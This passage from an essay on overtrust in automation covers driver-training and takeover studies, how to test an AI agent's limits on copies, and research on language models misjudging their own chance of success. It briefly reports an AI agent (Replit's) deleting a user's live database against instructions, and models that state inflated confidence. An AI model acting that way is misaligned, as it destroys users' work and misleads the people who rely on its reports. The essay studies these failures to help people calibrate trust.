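The description had no measurable effect on how long drivers took to deal with the emergency. In 13 cases, the driver had not reacted after six seconds and an experimenter had to step in. The content of the training could explain the lack of effect, because it dealt with bends and worn lane markings. In one emergency, a safety driver used hidden controls to steer the car over the edge of its lane. In the other, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal a slow vehicle. Responding to that vehicle was a task for the speed control, which the training described in the same way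 to everyone. Several drivers watched the slow vehicle without braking and later said they had wanted to see what the car would do. They weren't necessarily overtrusting the car, because its speed control could cope with this event.

A description helps in a critical situation only if it names that situation. But a long list of warnings also has a drawback. Russell and colleagues cite a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which people read a correct description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out its possible failures, or one that included problems that never occurred. Their understanding of the system became more accurate as they used it, but those who had read incorrect information found this more effortful and ended up trusting the system less. Experience could correct their beliefs because they kept using the system in situations relevant to what they had read. It would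 not correct beliefs about a limit that appears once in 2,000 uses, so a manual should put such limits first.

### Practising with failures

A failure in training gives people evidence about the critical situation without the damage. The driver in the first example thought it 99.5% likely that her car braked for almost anything and 0.5% likely that it missed most stationary obstacles. If she watches it run into a foam lorry once, the 99.5% falls to about 18% by Bayes' rule. Her estimate of the chance that the car will brake for a stationary obstacle falls from 99.45% to about 26%, well below the 99% she needs to rely on it.

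*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested training that exposes people to a program's mistakes. The 24 participants supervised a simulated process plant with the help of a program that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some saw the program make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could make them. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the program's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

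People may learn only narrow lessons this way. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people on a similar simulation. The automation worked perfectly for some, sometimes missed faults for others, and sometimes misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of error. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the automation could miss faults, but apparently not that it could misdiagnose them. The differences in trust produced by the training also disappeared during the test.

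Experiencing a failure can quickly change how drivers respond to the next one. In a simulator experiment reported in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 13 people supervised a self-steering car, hands off the wheel, while doing a memory task on a laptop. The car drove straight at a fallen tree, and ten of them did nothing. A minute later it drove at a stalled motorcycle, and only two did nothing. Cabrall and colleagues do not expect this to carry over to ordinary driving, where hazards are much rarer. The participants may simply have been more alert after the first hazard, which would soon wear off, whereas a corrected belief about the car could last.

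Training that includes failures can correct a wrong belief about what a system can do, but someone has to choose the right failures, and the training takes time and equipment. Airlines can pay for simulators, but a person who buys a car or opens a chatbot usually gets no training.

### Deliberate imperfection

Designers could instead remind people during everyday use that a system is imperfect. Ullrich and colleagues raise the possibility of using small deliberate failures or other signs. For example, the feeding robot might spill some food while its owner is at home.

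Research on alarms suggests how this could help. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Bliss and Acton in which a warning of approaching vehicles was right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and drivers knew roughly how reliable it was. Drivers whose alarm was right only half the time collided less often than those whose alarm was always right. They checked their mirrors before swerving, while the others seemed to swerve more and more carelessly. But drivers also responded less often to the less reliable alarms, which makes those alarms less useful when they are right.

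A staged error is also poor evidence of the system's real limits. If the robot spills food because a designer programmed it to, users can't learn from the spill whether it will jam in the fourth week. Even a real, visible mistake, the lane drift in the second Volvo experiment, did not prevent crashes. Users who found out that some errors were staged might also dismiss the real ones. And a company that makes its product worse on purpose may lose customers to competitors.

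One way to reveal the mismatch early is to show people the system's real difficulties as they arise. Seppelt and Lee, cited by Russell and colleagues, concluded from simulations that easily understood feedback at the edge of drivers' attention could help them form accurate expectations of adaptive cruise control. A display could, for instance, mark every object the car has detected. A driver who sees a lorry on the road but not on the display then has evidence that the car hasn't detected it. But drivers have to look at the display to read that much detail, and in an emergency they should be looking at the road.

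A robot's appearance may matter too. Ullrich and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that designers avoid features that lead people to treat robots as human. This might stop users from assuming that a robot has human abilities, but it would not tell them what the robot can do.

### Testing at the limits and pooling failures

Users can also look for a system's limits when a failure would do little harm. A programmer who wants to know how long a task her AI agent can handle could give it old jobs whose results she already has, starting with ten-minute ones and doubling the length each time. Six doublings take her past ten hours. She should run several trials at each length, because an agent that fails half of all five-hour jobs still has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single one.

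The same approach works for instructions. If she wants to rely on "do not change the database", she can give the agent a copy of the database and run the task 100 times. An agent that ignores the instruction in one run out of 50 has an 87% chance of ignoring it at least once in those 100 runs. The user whose database Replit's agent deleted could have run such a test first.

A test on a copy corrects a false belief only if the copy resembles the real system in the ways that matter. A live database, for example, may be larger than its copy or contain an error message that the copy lacks. Road tests are more expensive, and drivers should not look for the limits of their brakes in traffic. Manufacturers and independent laboratories have to run those tests and tell drivers the results, so drivers must again rely on descriptions, with the same difficulties as before.

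One person's record is weak evidence, as the two systems with the same clean record showed, but pooling failures across users makes up for this. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation had been on shortly before the impact. These reports can reveal repeated patterns, such as collisions with crossing lorries. They are less useful for estimating c(s), because nobody reports how often cars met the same situation without crashing. They also leave out the many times a driver intervened and prevented a crash. Those interventions provide much of the same information without anyone being killed, but usually only the manufacturer can see them. For language models, even the failures are hard to count, because users miss many of them.

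### Requests to take over

Some designs aim to prevent harm whatever the person believes. For example, a car can ask the driver to take over shortly before a situation it can't handle. Pipkorn tested this with the scenario from the Volvo experiments, in which a car in front swerves to reveal a stationary object. Drivers first spent 30 minutes in a car that was fully responsible for the driving, so they could do other things. The request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would have reached the object, which gave drivers about 15 or 6 seconds to prepare before the object was revealed. Nobody crashed, and drivers who got the early request often began braking before they could see the object.

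A third group steered by hand and used only adaptive cruise control. They received no request, and none of them crashed either. This supports the view that most people can avoid the object if they know avoiding it is their job, either from a message or because they are already steering.

The requests worked partly because the experiment simulated a very capable system. A driver hidden in the back seat played the part of the automation, and the request arrived before the object was visible. A real car can send such a request only if it detects the object or receives information about it from another source. The car in the Williston crash never detected the lorry, so nothing triggered a request.

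Drivers also need time after a request to take over. Pipkorn gave 30 people four such requests each on public roads. All of them took over within ten seconds, but in 72% of cases they first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. They looked at the road less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds, and about 5% switched the automation off without having looked ahead. All the participants worked for Volvo, so other drivers may respond differently. In a simulator study by Banks and Stanton, cited by Russell and colleagues, almost a quarter of drivers failed to regain control after a request, possibly because the display confused them.

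Requests can also create a new false belief that the situation is safe whenever the system is silent. Russell and colleagues cite a simulator study by Abe and Richardson in which drivers who got a late collision alarm sometimes braked later than drivers with no alarm, possibly because they were waiting for it.

Whether requests help overall then depends on what share of the obstacles the car detects. Suppose that without requests, drivers crash into 28% of the obstacles the car can't handle, as in the Volvo experiments. Suppose also that with requests, they avoid every obstacle the car announces but crash into 60% of the others because they have stopped watching. If the car announces 90% of the obstacles, drivers crash into 6% overall instead of 28%. If it announces fewer than about 53%, the requests do more harm than good. Even at 90%, the remaining crashes all happen when the driver had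 a false belief and no warning.

### Automation as the backup

Cabrall and colleagues tried reversing the roles, so that the person drove and the automation stepped in when she stopped paying attention. A camera tracked her eyes, and if she looked away for too long, the automation steered and slowed the car until she looked back. In one version, looking away was enough to trigger the automation, while in another the car also had to be about to leave the road or hit something. Half of the drivers in each version had a display that showed when the automation was on, and the rest believed they were driving an ordinary car.

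The experiment involved 91 students in seven groups. People who supervised an automated car made no response to 16 of 52 hazards (31%). The experimenters judged that drivers with the backup had failed to notice the hazard, or had not tried to avoid it, in three of 102 encounters (3%). The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the first came from steering and braking data and the second from the experimenters' notes. Drivers with the backup also looked away less, 54% of the time compared with 75%.

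However, 45 of the 102 hazard encounters in the backup groups ended in a collision, compared with none of 24 when people drove without automation. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the collisions to flaws in the experiment. In 18 cases, the system gave or kept control at the wrong moment. In the other 19, drivers were trying to avoid the hazard but could not get control back from the automation. Better engineering might fix that, but it is also a real danger of the design. The automation could not detect either hazard, whether it was the backup or the main driver.

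They also conclude that intervening only when the driver was distracted and there was a danger reduced unnecessary interventions without harming safety. The time that cars spent off the road supports this, but the collision data do not.

| First hazard (fallen tree) | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No automation | 0 of 12 |
| Backup when the driver looks away | 10 of 26 |
| Backup when the driver looks away and the car detects danger | 20 of 25 |

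The second hazard is a poor basis for comparison because many drivers may never have reached it. It appeared about 2.3 km into the drive, or two minutes at 70 km/h, but drivers whose backup responded only to their eyes averaged just 1.9 km for the whole trip. The 3% figure therefore probably includes many hazards that drivers never reached. The experiment also used a simple desktop simulator, and each drive lasted less than three minutes. It shows that keeping people in charge can hold their attention, but not yet that a backup makes them safer.

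A programmer can limit the damage from an AI agent in simpler ways. She can withhold permission to delete files, or rely on an automatic check like the one that replaced most approval requests in Claude Code. She can also keep backups, which reduce the loss from a deletion. Suppose she believes that an agent will leave her live database intact with probability 0.999, when the true figure is 0.97. If success gains her 1 and a deletion loses her 99, relying on the agent is worthwhile only when that probability is above 0.99, so she overtrusts it. With an hourly copy, a deletion might lose her only 1. The threshold then falls to 0.5, and she is right to rely on the agent even though her belief is still wrong. The error would matter again if she moved to a project without copies.

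### When a model states its own limits

People who can't test a language model themselves could still avoid overtrusting it if it warned them when it was likely to fail. The companies that build the models want this behaviour. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to express no more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

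Both instructions require a model to estimate its own chance of success. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident. To test whether models learn from failure, they offered each one nine programming jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. It could do about half of the jobs, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting all of them, and 50 cents per job offered by accepting only those it could do.

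Some models earned more with experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had learned by the fifth offer to accept only about half of the jobs, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned almost nothing. The models that earned more had mostly learned to turn down more jobs. They became little or no better at predicting which jobs they would fail, much like people who lose trust in a whole system after a few errors. The models chose sensibly given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, which is the same mistake people make when they overtrust a machine.

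In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems and estimated their chance of success after every step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. Several of them became better at distinguishing their successes from their failures when they reviewed their finished work. Models trained to reason step by step did no better than the others.

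The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and their successors may do better. Overconfidence on single tasks fell from one Claude model to the next, though not among the GPT models. But in the 2026 engineering tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes stated the flaw in a problem and then solved the problem anyway.

A good estimate also has to reach the reader. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates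 became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording can correct a user's belief if the model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy.

A fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes" may teach a new user that errors happen, but it can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, because it appears with every answer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. With the fixed notice, the chance that any given answer is wrong is still 10%. If the model instead flags 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with fewer than 5% of the rest.

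But a model can warn only about limits it can detect. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrong answers it failed to flag concern one tax rule, that users asked about this rule 50 times, and that the model never flagged an answer about it. A user who has learned that 95% of unflagged answers are right will expect the same for this rule, but only 40% of the answers about it are right. Before the model started flagging answers, she would have expected 90%. The better warnings on other topics have therefore made her estimate for this rule less accurate, and she will find out only if someone checks the answers against the tax code.
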